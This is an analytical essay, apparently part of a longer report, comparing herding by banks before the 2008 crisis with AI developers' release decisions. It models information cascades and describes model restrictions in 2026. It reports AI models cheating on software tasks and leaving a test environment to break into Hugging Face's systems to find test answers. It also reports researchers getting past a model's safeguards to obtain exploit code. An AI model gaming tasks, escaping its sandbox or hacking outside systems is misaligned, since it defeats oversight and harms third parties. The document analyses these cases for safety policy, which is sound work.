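In July 2007 Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance", as CNNMoney recounts. He had left by November, after $11 billion of new write-downs, and the US government later owned a third of the bank.

Prince's remark is weaker evidence about mortgages than its fame suggests. The Irish Times' *Citigroup chiefs sorry for losses on mortgage securities* (2010) reports that Prince said he had been talking about leveraged lending, or loans to companies that already have heavy debts. He also said that he had asked regulators to curb risky lending. A press report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010) adds that he believed Citigroup would have lost staff and market share if it had held back.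 Anthropic made almost the same argument when it rewrote its safety framework in 2026.

Two years before Prince's remark, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund explained in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) how this kind of competition encourages hidden risks. He pointed out that investors judge fund managers against other managers, and that a good year attracts much more money than a bad year drives away. A manager can therefore get ahead by taking "tail" risks, which pay a little extra most of the time and very occasionally cause a disaster. Managers can also protect themselves by buying what everyone else buys, because they then can't do much worse than their peers.

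Suppose an investment adds 2 percentage points to a manager's return in 95% of years and subtracts 50 in the other 5%. On average it loses 0.6 points a year. But the manager has a 77% chance of beating a cautious rival five years in a row, and by then many of the rival's clients may have left. If the large loss comes, a manager who made the same bet as everyone else can blame the market, and Rajan thought such a manager would easily find another job.

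A manager in this position copies other managers without learning anything about safety from them. Rajan was mainly describing investment funds, but he expected banks to encourage risk-taking rather than restrain it. Banks could sell ordinary mortgages to the funds, which gave them a reason to issue more, and they often had to keep the most complicated part of the risk.

### Expecting a joint rescue

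Banks may also take the same risk because they expect the government to save them if they all fail together. Economists call this collective moral hazard. In a model Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer developed before the crisis, healthy banks can buy a single failed bank, but when many fail at once the government finds it cheaper to rescue them.

Farhi and Tirole, in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar conclusion by analysing monetary policy. A central bank that cuts interest rates to help banks in trouble also helps borrowers that don't need it. The harm from the cut is largely the same however many banks are in trouble, while the benefit grows with the amount they have borrowed. The cut therefore isn't worth making if only a few banks have taken risks, but the authorities have little choice if nearly all have. A careful bank then earns less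 than its rivals in good times and gives up its share of the rescue in bad ones.

In an invented example, a bank earns 3 from safe lending. Risky lending earns 5 in normal times but carries a 10% chance of a crash. A bank that fails alone loses 40, while one that fails with all the others gets help and loses only 10.

| | Other banks lend safely | Other banks take the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lend safely | 3.0 | 3.0 |
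| Take the risk | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Each bank does best by copying the others, even though they all know the exact chance of a crash and none is competing for customers. Banks in this position would behave much like banks in a cascade, but better information about the danger wouldn't stop them from copying each other.

Governments did rescue financial firms. In the summer of 2007, the German state bank KfW guaranteed €8.1 billion of obligations for IKB, a German lender with a troubled investment vehicle, according to GlobalCapital's *Fire brigade called to IKB but losses hidden in smoke*. The US authorities later put enormous sums into the financial system. But a rescue in 2008 doesn't prove that bankers were relying on one in 2005, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt without one. Bankers would also have had little reason to write down such an expectation, so its absence from their emails proves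 little.

### Mistaken beliefs

Competition and expected rescues could both lead a bank to take a risk it understood, but some evidence suggests that senior bankers didn't understand the risk. HousingWire reports that Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that $40 billion of top-rated securities on a $2 trillion balance sheet "would not in any way have excited my attention". The commission also published minutes of a 2007 meeting of bank supervisors, according to which senior managers at one firm had not fully appreciated the risk of the super-senior CDO layers it had kept.

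These statements are also convenient, because an executive who says he didn't know about a danger avoids admitting that he ignored it. Even if the statements are true, they don't show that one bank learned from another's decisions. Prince was confident because of a rating that every other bank could also see. If a hundred banks relied on the same mistaken rating, their agreement would be no better evidence than the rating itself.

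### The houses that bankers bought

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, inferred bankers' beliefs from how they bought and sold their own houses, rather than from what they said afterwards. Bankers who expected house prices to crash should have sold their houses, or at least avoided buying more, because neither their bonuses nor a rescue of their employer would have protected them from losses on those houses.

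Cheng and colleagues sampled 400 mid-level managers from the guest list of the securitisation industry's main conference in January 2006. The managers worked at 176 firms, and their jobs included trading and pricing mortgage securities. The researchers compared them with 400 analysts who followed large companies outside home building, and with 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. The analysts were a useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and had also done well in the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. Public records showed when people in all three groups had bought and sold homes.

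The mortgage managers were no more likely than the others to sell between 2004 and 2006. In 2005, they made about 12 purchases of second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with about 8 for the lawyers and 7 for the analysts. After adjustments for age and for already owning several homes, that year's gap between managers and analysts was clearly significant, but the gap between managers and lawyers was not. The gap with the analysts was larger in Southern California, where prices rose and fell more sharply than in New York, but that comparison involved only 52 people.

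The managers' home trading also cost them money. Cheng and colleagues calculated how each person would have done by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. By the end of 2010, the managers had fallen behind that benchmark by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts had. Managers who sold mortgage securities did about 6 percentage points worse than those who invested in them, which is evidence against the idea that the sellers saw the crash coming.

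Rising pay is the obvious alternative explanation. The managers' average income when they bought a home was 37% higher during the boom than before it, compared with 16% for the analysts. But if the managers had known that the good years would soon end, one would expect them to have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, and they didn't noticeably do so. They also sold many of the homes in 2007–2009, so they had probably expected their high pay to last.

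This is strong evidence that these managers did not foresee a national crash and carry on because their jobs rewarded it, but it is weaker evidence against smaller doubts. Someone who put the chance of a crash at 15% might still buy a beach house, while a bank with the same belief ought to have cut its exposure. The managers may also have known that subprime loans were bad without expecting house prices in general to fall. In October 2006, traders at Goldman Sachs complained of having to "distribute junk that nobody was dumb enough to take first time around". Cheng and colleagues also could not see the managers' other investments, which some may have used to protect themselves.

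House purchases also cannot show where the optimism came from. The managers might have taken reassurance from their rivals' participation, as in a cascade, or from ratings and years of rising prices. Their financial incentives may also have played a part. Cheng and colleagues point out that bad incentives can distort beliefs, so a banker could follow the market for competitive reasons and sincerely come to think it safe. Staff at an AI developer could likewise follow rivals' releases for competitive reasons and sincerely come to think that releasing is safe.

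### A public price for subprime risk

The boom began to collapse when the risk of subprime securities acquired a public price. The ABX indices, which began trading in 2006, tracked the cost of insuring groups of 20 subprime securities against losses. Before then, sceptics could refuse to buy mortgage securities, but few people would notice. The ABX let them buy insurance and make money if the loans went bad. Each such purchase pushed the index down, and other banks could see it fall.

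The index for one of the riskier layers fell in November 2006 and again in December, when two subprime lenders closed. After bad news from two of the largest lenders early in 2007, its two newest versions dropped three to four points in about a day, to 89 and 86, according to GlobalCapital's *ABX Crumbles On Double Dose Of Bad News*. A price of 100 would mean investors expected little trouble.

Goldman Sachs reacted quickly. It valued its mortgage holdings in line with the falling index, so it recorded losses every day, and in December its executives decided to sell what they could. The bank went from a $6 billion bet on mortgages that month to a $10 billion bet against them in February. Others saw the same index fall but did much less. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Citigroup and Merrill Lynch cut their exposure in some parts of the firm and raised it in others. In March,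 the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury both said that the damage appeared to be contained.

Lenders eventually forced the slower firms to act. When Goldman lowered its valuations, its figures went into the surveys that other firms used to value their own holdings. A fund whose securities had lost value had to give its lenders more collateral. Two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns got into trouble this way, and JP Morgan told the bank in April that it would be asking the funds for more collateral. One of their managers, Matthew Tannin, wrote privately that the funds should close if the latest analysis was anywhere near right. A few days later he told investors on a call that he was "very comfortable with exactly where we are", so a rival listening would have learned nothing about the analysis. The funds collapsed in June. A jury acquitted Tannin and his colleague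 Ralph Cioffi of fraud in 2009.

In July 2007 the rating agencies downgraded hundreds of mortgage securities. Banks could still argue over what the securities were worth until 9 August, when the large French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds and admitted that it could no longer value what they held. Money and Banking's *Looking back the financial crisis began 10 years ago this week* (2017) dates the real start of the crisis to that announcement.

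Short-term lending against such assets froze that month. *How Do Global Banks Scramble for Liquidity?* (Acharya, Afonso and Kovner, 2013) found that American banks replaced this funding with deposits and government-backed loans, while foreign banks, which had less access to either, cut their overnight lending to other banks. Some of this retreat may also have been herding. A lender that can't tell good securities from bad has a reason to refuse both when it sees others doing so.

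### Why earlier warnings changed so little

In the *FCIC Press Conference Transcript* (2011), the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission said that the crisis was avoidable and that people had "ignored or discounted" many warning signs. At a Federal Reserve meeting in June 2005, one participant called subprime lending "an accident waiting to happen". Another worried about how little lenders knew about their borrowers, but took comfort from banks' record profits and ample capital. Rajan gave his warning two months later.

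One problem was that the financial system had survived several shocks and looked healthy. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005) drew on 18 years of watching Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who placed great faith in private interest and technological change. Rajan had already answered the argument from experience by saying that calm doesn't mean there is no risk, especially when the risk is rare. If a dangerous financial system has a 5% chance of a crash each year and a safe one has none, ten years without a crash raise the odds that the system is safe by a factor of only 1.67.

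People with more specific evidence couldn't get others to act on it. Richard Bowen, who ran quality checks on mortgages at Citigroup, testified that he repeatedly told executives about loans that broke the bank's rules. He also said a chief risk officer had changed many decisions from "turn down" to "approved". Nobody outside the bank saw his results. John Snow, then Treasury secretary, called regulators together to discuss poor lending. He recalled that each one thought there might be a problem somewhere else.

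Banks could ignore Rajan's public speech and carry on as before. Falling ABX prices were harder to ignore because they reduced the recorded value of a bank's assets and led its lenders to ask for more collateral. This suggests that the earlier warnings failed partly because nobody lost money by disregarding them. Competition also discouraged caution, since a bank that acted on Rajan's warning in 2005 would have given up two years of profits before seeing any benefit.

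### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

AI developers resemble the banks in that they hold private test results their rivals see only in part, fear losing staff and customers if they hold back, and have a mostly good record so far. The mortgage boom therefore makes it more plausible that skilled, well-paid people could accept a shared danger. The best evidence from the boom concerns competition and common mistakes, but it doesn't show that banks set aside their own warnings because they took a rival's participation as proof of safety.

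AI also has no equivalent of the ABX. Shares in an AI company mostly reflect its expected profits, and they may rise if a dangerous model sells well. Mortgages were easier to price because missed payments showed up every month, and some subprime borrowers stopped paying almost at once. There is no monthly figure for how close AI models came to causing a catastrophe. A developer that thinks its rivals are reckless can't easily bet against them, as Goldman did, so it has less to gain from being right.

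A government can rescue banks by replacing the money they lose, but it can't undo an epidemic that somebody started with an AI model's help. AI developers might still hope for leniency if they all made the same mistake, because punishing every one of them could shut down much of the industry. A developer that expected such leniency would need less evidence of safety to launch alongside its rivals than to launch alone, though nobody has shown that AI companies think this way.

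There are also far fewer AI developers than financial firms. Cheng and colleagues' sample alone covered 176 financial firms, while twelve companies had published AI safety frameworks by the end of 2025. A small group should find it easier to agree on limits, and one company's public refusal is more noticeable. But a large market is more likely to include a few stubborn sceptics, and in finance they could move a price that everyone watched.

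AI releases are mostly easier to reverse than the banks' investments were. One bank could sell its mortgage securities, but the banks couldn't all sell at once, because somebody had to buy. When many tried, prices fell, which made the crisis worse. A developer that switches off a hosted model doesn't make its rivals' models more dangerous, so many developers could withdraw together without causing the same kind of collapse, though they would lose revenue and customers who depend on the models would suffer. Open-weight releases, however, are harder to reverse than the banks' investments, because developers can't recall published weights, whereas a bank could at least sell its securities at a loss.

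## How strong a disclosure must be to break a cascade

The mortgage boom continued for almost two years after Rajan's warning. An information cascade should be much easier to stop, because it rests only on the few decisions people made before they stopped using their own evidence. In theory, a single public disclosure of bad news can end a run of launches that looks unanimous. Laboratory experiments only partly support this prediction.

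A cascade breaks when developers' private evidence affects their decisions again. This happens as soon as developers with alarming evidence start to withhold their models, even if those with reassuring evidence still launch.

### One published alarm

In the six-developer example, the public odds of safety stall at 64 to 1 after two launches. Suppose an outside laboratory runs a test of the same quality and publishes an alarm, lowering the public odds to 16 to 1. A developer whose own test gives an alarm is then at 4 to 1, below the launch threshold of 9 to 1, so it withholds. A developer whose test gives a clear is at 64 to 1 and launches. Rivals can again infer a developer's test result from its decision, so the cascade has broken.

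Even an alarm from a weaker test, one that is right 65% of the time, would be enough if disclosed. A developer whose own test raises an alarm withholds once the public odds are below 36 to 1, so the disclosure only has to divide those odds by about 1.8.

The strength of disclosure needed to break a cascade doesn't depend on how many developers have launched. The launch that started the cascade revealed one clear, and just before it, a developer who saw an alarm would still have withheld. One published alarm cancels that clear, so a developer who sees an alarm would withhold again. Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if publishing one more signal like those people already hold could break it.

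Stopping the developers with clears is much harder. The public odds would have to fall below 2.25 to 1, so the disclosure must divide them by more than 28. That takes three published alarms, which divide the odds by 64, since two divide them by only 16. The table also shows how often the industry would eventually settle on withholding if similar developers kept arriving and everyone saw their decisions.

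| Published alarms | Public odds of safety | Developer with an alarm | Developer with a clear | Industry ends up withholding if models are dangerous | Industry ends up withholding if models are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 to 1 | launches | launches | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 16 to 1 | withholds | launches | 76% | 5% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | withholds | launches | 95% | 24% |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | withholds | withholds | 100% | 100% |

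After one published alarm, a single clear is enough to restart the cascade. If the models are dangerous, the next developer has a 20% chance of getting a false clear. Otherwise it withholds its model, and the odds return to the example's starting point of 4 to 1, from which the chance of a deployment cascade is 4.8%. The total chance that launches resume for good is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.048, or about 24%.

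One alarm therefore usually stops the industry when it should stop, and rarely does so otherwise. Three alarms stop everyone, but they also start a withholding cascade, in which no one's later clear results affect release decisions.

### Sudden reversals

A disclosure can also reveal evidence that the cascade had hidden. Suppose all six developers host their models, can withdraw them without loss, and have caused no harm yet. Developers 3 to 6 launched despite alarms, so the published alarm leaves each of them at 4 to 1, and all four withdraw. If they do so at the same moment, rivals can infer four more alarms, and the public odds fall to 16 / 4⁴, or 1 to 16. Developers 1 and 2 then withdraw too. The published alarm by itself divided the odds by 4, and the four withdrawals that followed brought the total reduction to a factor of 1,024.

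If the developers decided one after another, two withdrawals would bring the odds to 1 to 1. The rest would then withdraw regardless of their test results, so their alarms would stay hidden. If developers 3 to 6 had all received clears, none would have withdrawn, and the public odds would have risen to 4,096 to 1.

Andrew Caplin and John Leahy described sudden reversals of this kind in 1994. In their model, firms carry on as usual while each privately collects bad news, until some stop and the others learn how common the bad news was.

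### When waiting is costly

Competitive pressure makes launches harder to stop. If a developer loses c by withholding its model after a rival has launched, the cascade can start one launch earlier, at public odds of 16 to 1.

| Cost of withholding (c) | Launch threshold | Public odds in the cascade | Published alarms needed to break it | Published alarms needed to stop everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
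| 0 | 9 to 1 | 64 to 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.33 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.67 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.11 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 0 | 16 to 1 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

At c = 2, one alarm is still enough, because it cancels the clear that started the cascade. At c = 5, cancelling that clear leaves the public odds at 4 to 1. A developer with its own alarm is then at 1 to 1, which is above its threshold under the greater pressure, so it launches even without the evidence from the earlier clear.

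An early disclosure can remove some of the competitive pressure. Suppose c is 5 and the alarm is disclosed when only developer 1 has launched. Developer 1's odds fall to 4 to 1, below its threshold, which is still 9 to 1 because no rival has launched, so it withdraws. Developer 2 then faces no pressure either and withholds its model if it gets an alarm. If all six have launched, the same disclosure changes nothing, because each is afraid to be the only one to withdraw.

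### Doubt and dissent

A cascade can break without any news. Bikhchandani and colleagues imagine 100 people in a cascade, followed by a 10% chance that the right answer is redrawn at random. The new draw may match the old one, so the answer changes only 5% of the time. But that possibility is enough for the 101st person to follow her own signal instead of the crowd, and the chance that the crowd eventually switches is a little over 9%. If such changes can happen at any time, the information behind a cascade becomes outdated and somebody eventually follows her own signal again.

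New generations of AI models create doubts like this. In the six-developer example, a small chance that the next model is a separate case is enough to make a developer with an alarm withhold the model.

People who ignore the crowd also add new evidence. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2018) studies a long line of people, some of whom act only on their own signals. Everyone knows how common these people are but not who they are. They contradict a wrong crowd more often than a right one, so others can eventually tell from the number of dissenters whether the crowd is right. They help others but make more mistakes themselves, so they should become rarer further down the line. Peres and colleagues prove that the best rate at position t is proportional to 1/t.

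With signals that are right 80% of the time, the formula gives the person in position t a probability of about 9.9/t of ignoring the crowd. The first nine people should all ignore it, and the hundredth should do so about 10% of the time, for a total of about 55 people in the first thousand. The chance of a mistake falls to roughly 2% for the hundredth person, while in an ordinary cascade with the same signals it would stay near 6%. The result describes very long lines and assumes even starting odds, so it can't be applied directly to six developers. It does suggest that an industry this small is still at the stage where independent decisions are most valuable.

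A developer in a cascade refuses to launch only if it goes by its own test and that test raises an alarm, so a visible refusal is as informative as a published alarm. Suppose each developer in the cascade has a 10% chance of going by its own test alone, and so launches with probability 98% if the models are safe and 92% if they are dangerous. Each launch then multiplies the odds that the models are safe by only 1.07, while a refusal divides them by 4. Offsetting one refusal would take about 22 launches.

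### Experiments on breaking cascades

Anderson and Holt, whose urn experiment showed cascades forming, also tried to break them. In some rounds they showed everyone one or two extra balls after the fourth guess. The cascade collapsed on only five of the 13 occasions when a participant held several draws that contradicted the crowd.

In *Are more informed agents able to shatter information cascade in the lab?*, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (1998) asked whether better-informed people can end a cascade. In *Fragility of information cascades*, Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2009) tested this with 96 students in Strasbourg. In each round, nine students guessed in turn which of two urns the computer had chosen. Each saw the earlier guesses and one ball, which indicated the correct urn two-thirds of the time. Seven other students saw the same guesses, but their ball indicated the correct urn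 80% of the time. In theory, these seven should always trust their ball over a cascade.

They did so only a third of the time, and 15% of the time after five or more identical guesses. Students' stated confidence in the crowd's answer rose with each extra guess, although in theory those guesses contained no information.

It may often have been reasonable for students with the better ball to follow a long run of guesses, because the less-informed students didn't copy reliably. When their own ball disagreed, only 24% of them followed a single guess for the likelier urn, and 64% followed two identical guesses, so extra guesses still provided some evidence. At those rates, three identical guesses for the likelier urn justify odds of about 4.3 to 1. The better ball could shift those odds only by a factor of 4, which isn't enough to reverse them. If AI developers sometimes act on their own alarms,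 a long run of launches also provides real evidence, and a modest disclosure shouldn't overturn it.

Cascades look much less stable in longer experiments. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) had people guess in sequences of 20 or 40 and described the resulting cascades as "ephemeral". In the working-paper version, a cascade formed and lasted to the end in only 17 of 206 shorter sequences and 8 of 116 longer ones. Cascades broke without any public news because people went against the crowd. Their dissent was informative, since 84% of them had a ball that contradicted the crowd's guess.

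When a wrong cascade broke and another formed, the new one was right more than 21% of the time, while right cascades turned into wrong ones less than 6% of the time. Cascades therefore corrected themselves, but slowly, since nearly four in five of the new cascades that followed a wrong one repeated the same wrong answer.

The instability also depended on weak evidence, since the balls in these sequences gave the right answer only 56% or 67% of the time. In one extra session where they gave the right answer 75% of the time, cascades lasted to the end in 28 of 30 sequences. The tests in the six-developer example give the right answer 80% of the time, so spontaneous dissent might be just as rare there.

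The number of people who receive the news also matters. Shachat and Srinivasan (2011) ran small markets in which eight people traded an asset while new information about its value arrived. When only one trader saw each piece of information, prices got stuck and reflected none of it. Showing it to two traders didn't solve the problem. Prices stopped getting stuck only when four traders, half the market, saw it.

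### What makes a disclosure effective

An alarm with a nominal strength of 4 can have much less effect in practice. Each row of the table starts from public odds of 64 to 1, with no penalty for waiting, and shows what a developer with its own alarm does after somebody publishes another alarm.

| The published alarm | Public odds afterwards | Odds for a developer with its own alarm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
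| comes from an independent, credible test of the shared capability | 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 | withhold |
| repeats a result that everyone had already counted | 64 to 1 | 16 to 1 | launch |
| comes from a source that half the time would raise an alarm whatever its test showed | 43 to 1 | 10.7 to 1 | launch |
| comes from one of ten groups that publish only alarms | 57 to 1 | 14 to 1 | launch |
| has only a 25% chance of applying to other companies' models | 42 to 1 | 10.5 to 1 | launch |
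| comes from a test that the developer's own test merely repeats half the time | 16 to 1 | 10.7 to 1 | launch |

A disclosure affects only developers for whom the evidence is new. Rivals have already counted developer 1's clear, so publishing it would change nothing, while publishing developer 3's alarm would have the full effect on everyone except developer 3, which already knew.

A competitor that wants to slow others down might exaggerate a danger. If rivals think there is more than about a 36% chance that the source would have raised the alarm anyway, the disclosure no longer breaks the cascade. A developer that reports a danger in its own product is easier to believe, since the report may cost it sales.

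Selective publication is a problem even when every source is honest. If ten groups independently test a safe model, each with a 20% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Readers who see one alarm and know nothing about the other nine tests have therefore learned very little. An alarm would be stronger evidence if the group reporting it had promised in advance to publish every result.

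The 25% row assumes that the tested product is otherwise a separate case, with the original 4 to 1 odds of being safe. Rivals could reasonably disregard a flaw in one company's monitoring software, but not a danger that comes with a general level of capability.

In the last row, the disclosure lowers the public odds to 16 to 1, but the developer's own alarm then divides them by only 1.5 because the two tests overlap. An outside test helps most if it uses a method that developers don't.

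### What can blunt a disclosure

Reassuring evidence can offset alarming evidence, especially if it comes early. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when a public signal slightly more accurate than anyone's private one arrives at the start, everyone follows it and does worse on average than without it. Strong evidence is safer late in the sequence. If a developer whose test is right 91% of the time gets an alarm after several launches, its odds that release is safe fall from 64 to 1 to about 6 to 1, and it withholds. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so the most respected judges could not sway the rest.

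Developers who mistake copied launches for independent tests need far more evidence to break from a cascade. After five launches, such a developer would need to see four published alarms before acting on one of its own. The Strasbourg students' confidence grew with every guess, which suggests that developers could make this mistake, though some of the students' extra confidence was justified.

Secret refusals can also let a broken cascade restart. Suppose the models are dangerous and one published alarm has lowered the public odds to 16 to 1. If later developers withhold their models secretly, and rivals draw no conclusion from the silence, the odds stay at 16 to 1 until a developer gets a false clear and launches. The chance that this happens within the next four developers is 59%. If refusals are public, the chance that the cascade ever restarts is 24%.

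Marginal-risk reasoning can cancel the effect of a disclosure entirely. In the earlier example of added harm, developer 2 needs odds of about 2.5 to 1 to launch, because it isn't sure that developer 1's model shares any danger its own model has. After developer 1 launches and developer 2 gets an alarm of its own, developer 2's odds are 4 to 1, so it launches.

Now somebody tests developer 1's model and publishes an alarming result, which lowers developer 2's odds to 1 to 1. That is below its threshold of 9 to 1, so it should withhold. But if the test also convinces developer 2 that any danger in its own model is already present in developer 1's, launching looks less harmful, so its threshold falls to 0.9 to 1 and it launches. If developer 1 withdrew its model, the threshold would return to 9 to 1 and developer 2 would withhold.

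## Disclosures that stopped or slowed launches in 2026

In theory, a single credible alarm can make developers act on their own warnings again. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted, delayed or withdrew several of their most capable models after bad news about AI risks. These cases test the theory only roughly, because the companies also faced pressure from the US government, their own staff and future shareholders.

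| Date in 2026 | Bad news | What stopped or slowed | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert | Anthropic's general release of a model this strong | nine weeks |
| 12 June | Amazon researchers had got round some of Fable 5's safeguards | Fable 5, for all users | 19 days |
| 26 June | US officials were worried about GPT-5.6's cyber abilities | general release of GPT-5.6 | 13 days |
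| 21 July | OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face | some training at OpenAI, and later at Anthropic | two weeks or more |
| 7 August | Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical level | parts of Astra's development, and its launch | 27 days until launch |

### Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Within weeks the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that such abilities would soon spread and said it wanted to give defenders a head start. It offered the model to eleven large partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software.

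The best explanation for this decision is new evidence about risk from Anthropic's own work with the model. The company's safety framework did not require the restriction. But restricting the model cost Anthropic less than shelving it would have, because the announcement advertised the model's strength and partners who had used up their free credits would pay two and a half times the later price of Fable 5.

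OpenAI only partly followed Anthropic's example. A week later it gave verified security professionals GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a response to similar risks, but with wider access than Anthropic allowed. By early May OpenAI was selling a newer model, GPT-5.5, to the general public with stricter guardrails and offering vetted defenders a more permissive version.

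GPT-5.5 was nearly as capable as Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran both on a simulated 32-step attack on a company, which no model before Mythos had completed. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). That gap is weak evidence of a difference, because two models that each had a 25% chance of success on each attempt would differ by at least one success in ten attempts about 79% of the time.

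Anthropic's warning therefore kept models of roughly this strength off the general market for at most about a month. OpenAI may have taken the warning seriously and judged its own guardrails good enough, or it may have wanted the customers Anthropic was turning away.

On 9 June Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement. It launched Fable 5 for everyone and gave trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. It may not have been copying OpenAI, because it had said in April that it hoped to release models this strong once it had better safeguards.

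### Fable 5

Fable 5 was on sale for three days before Anthropic switched it off. Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

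The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

Anthropic denied that Amazon had found anything unusual. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had seen the Amazon report, also thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked questions defenders would normally ask, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

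If weaker models can produce the same demonstration, the demonstration is no evidence that Fable 5 is more dangerous than they are. A bypass is also only weak evidence that the model's safeguards are weak, because Anthropic warned at launch that people would find bypasses. Suppose testers can find a narrow bypass in 99% of models with weak safeguards and 95% of models with strong ones. Finding one then lowers the odds that the safeguards are strong by only about 4%.

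A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, would be much more informative. If testers would find one in 40% of weakly protected models and 5% of well-protected ones, finding one would divide the odds that a model is well protected by 8. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in early testing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*.

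The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the best argument for the government's side. Anthropic had itself decided that the model without safeguards was too risky to release publicly. If people could easily get round the safeguards, Fable 5 would give the public much the same model. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't fully answer this, because it covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, and a more determined attacker might have got further with a similar approach. Anthropic replied that the technique reached only routine defensive work, which its classifiers block as a precaution, and that US government testers had found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

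On this evidence, the finding gave modest cause for alarm, and Fable 5 went offline because the government ordered it. Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. Such an order doesn't break a cascade in the theoretical sense, because the developer must stop whatever its own tests show, so its rivals learn nothing about those tests.

Anthropic also defended Fable 5 with the baseline argument. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company argued that its safeguards made the model's risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. Anthropic used GPT-5.5 to help justify its own launch, but didn't claim that GPT-5.5 was safe.

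On 22 June, while the suspension kept Fable 5 offline, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that rivalled Mythos but drew much less political reaction, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). OpenAI may have gone ahead because it agreed with Anthropic that Amazon's finding was minor, or because it saw a chance to win customers.

### GPT-5.6

Four days later, government officials asked OpenAI to begin with a limited preview of GPT-5.6, which it had planned to release widely. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and OpenAI told the government who they were. OpenAI said this arrangement shouldn't become "the long-term default", and it released the model broadly on 9 July.

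The government's request to OpenAI was compulsion in practice, although it wasn't an order. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that officials had cybersecurity concerns similar to those behind the controls on Fable 5. The government caused both delays, though someone who saw only the dates might think OpenAI had learned caution from Anthropic's experience.

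A more specific warning about GPT-5.6 had less visible effect. METR reported that it had caught Sol, the strongest version of the model, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR was somewhat reassured by signs that OpenAI was detecting such behaviour, and OpenAI went ahead with the general release. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that Sol had helped to break into another company's systems during a test.

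### The Hugging Face incident

In mid-July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking abilities of Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models had left the test environment to look for the test's answers.

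OpenAI immediately stopped some of the research in which its models could run code or use the internet, and restarted it in stages under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to launch, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model, which it had never intended to launch, but did not announce that it was withdrawing Sol. It later said that Sol's normal safeguards would probably have prevented the break-in.

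New evidence was probably the main reason for the pause. Axios reported in July that Altman said the incident had forced it. In August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but the company's announcement that day named the incident as one of two developments behind the changes. Concern for its reputation may have influenced OpenAI's decision to disclose, since Hugging Face had already told law enforcement about the break-in and OpenAI would have struggled to keep its part secret.

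The incident happened during internal testing, so ending follow-on launches would not eliminate this kind of risk. Developers that withheld their models but continued to train and test them could still have a similar accident.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

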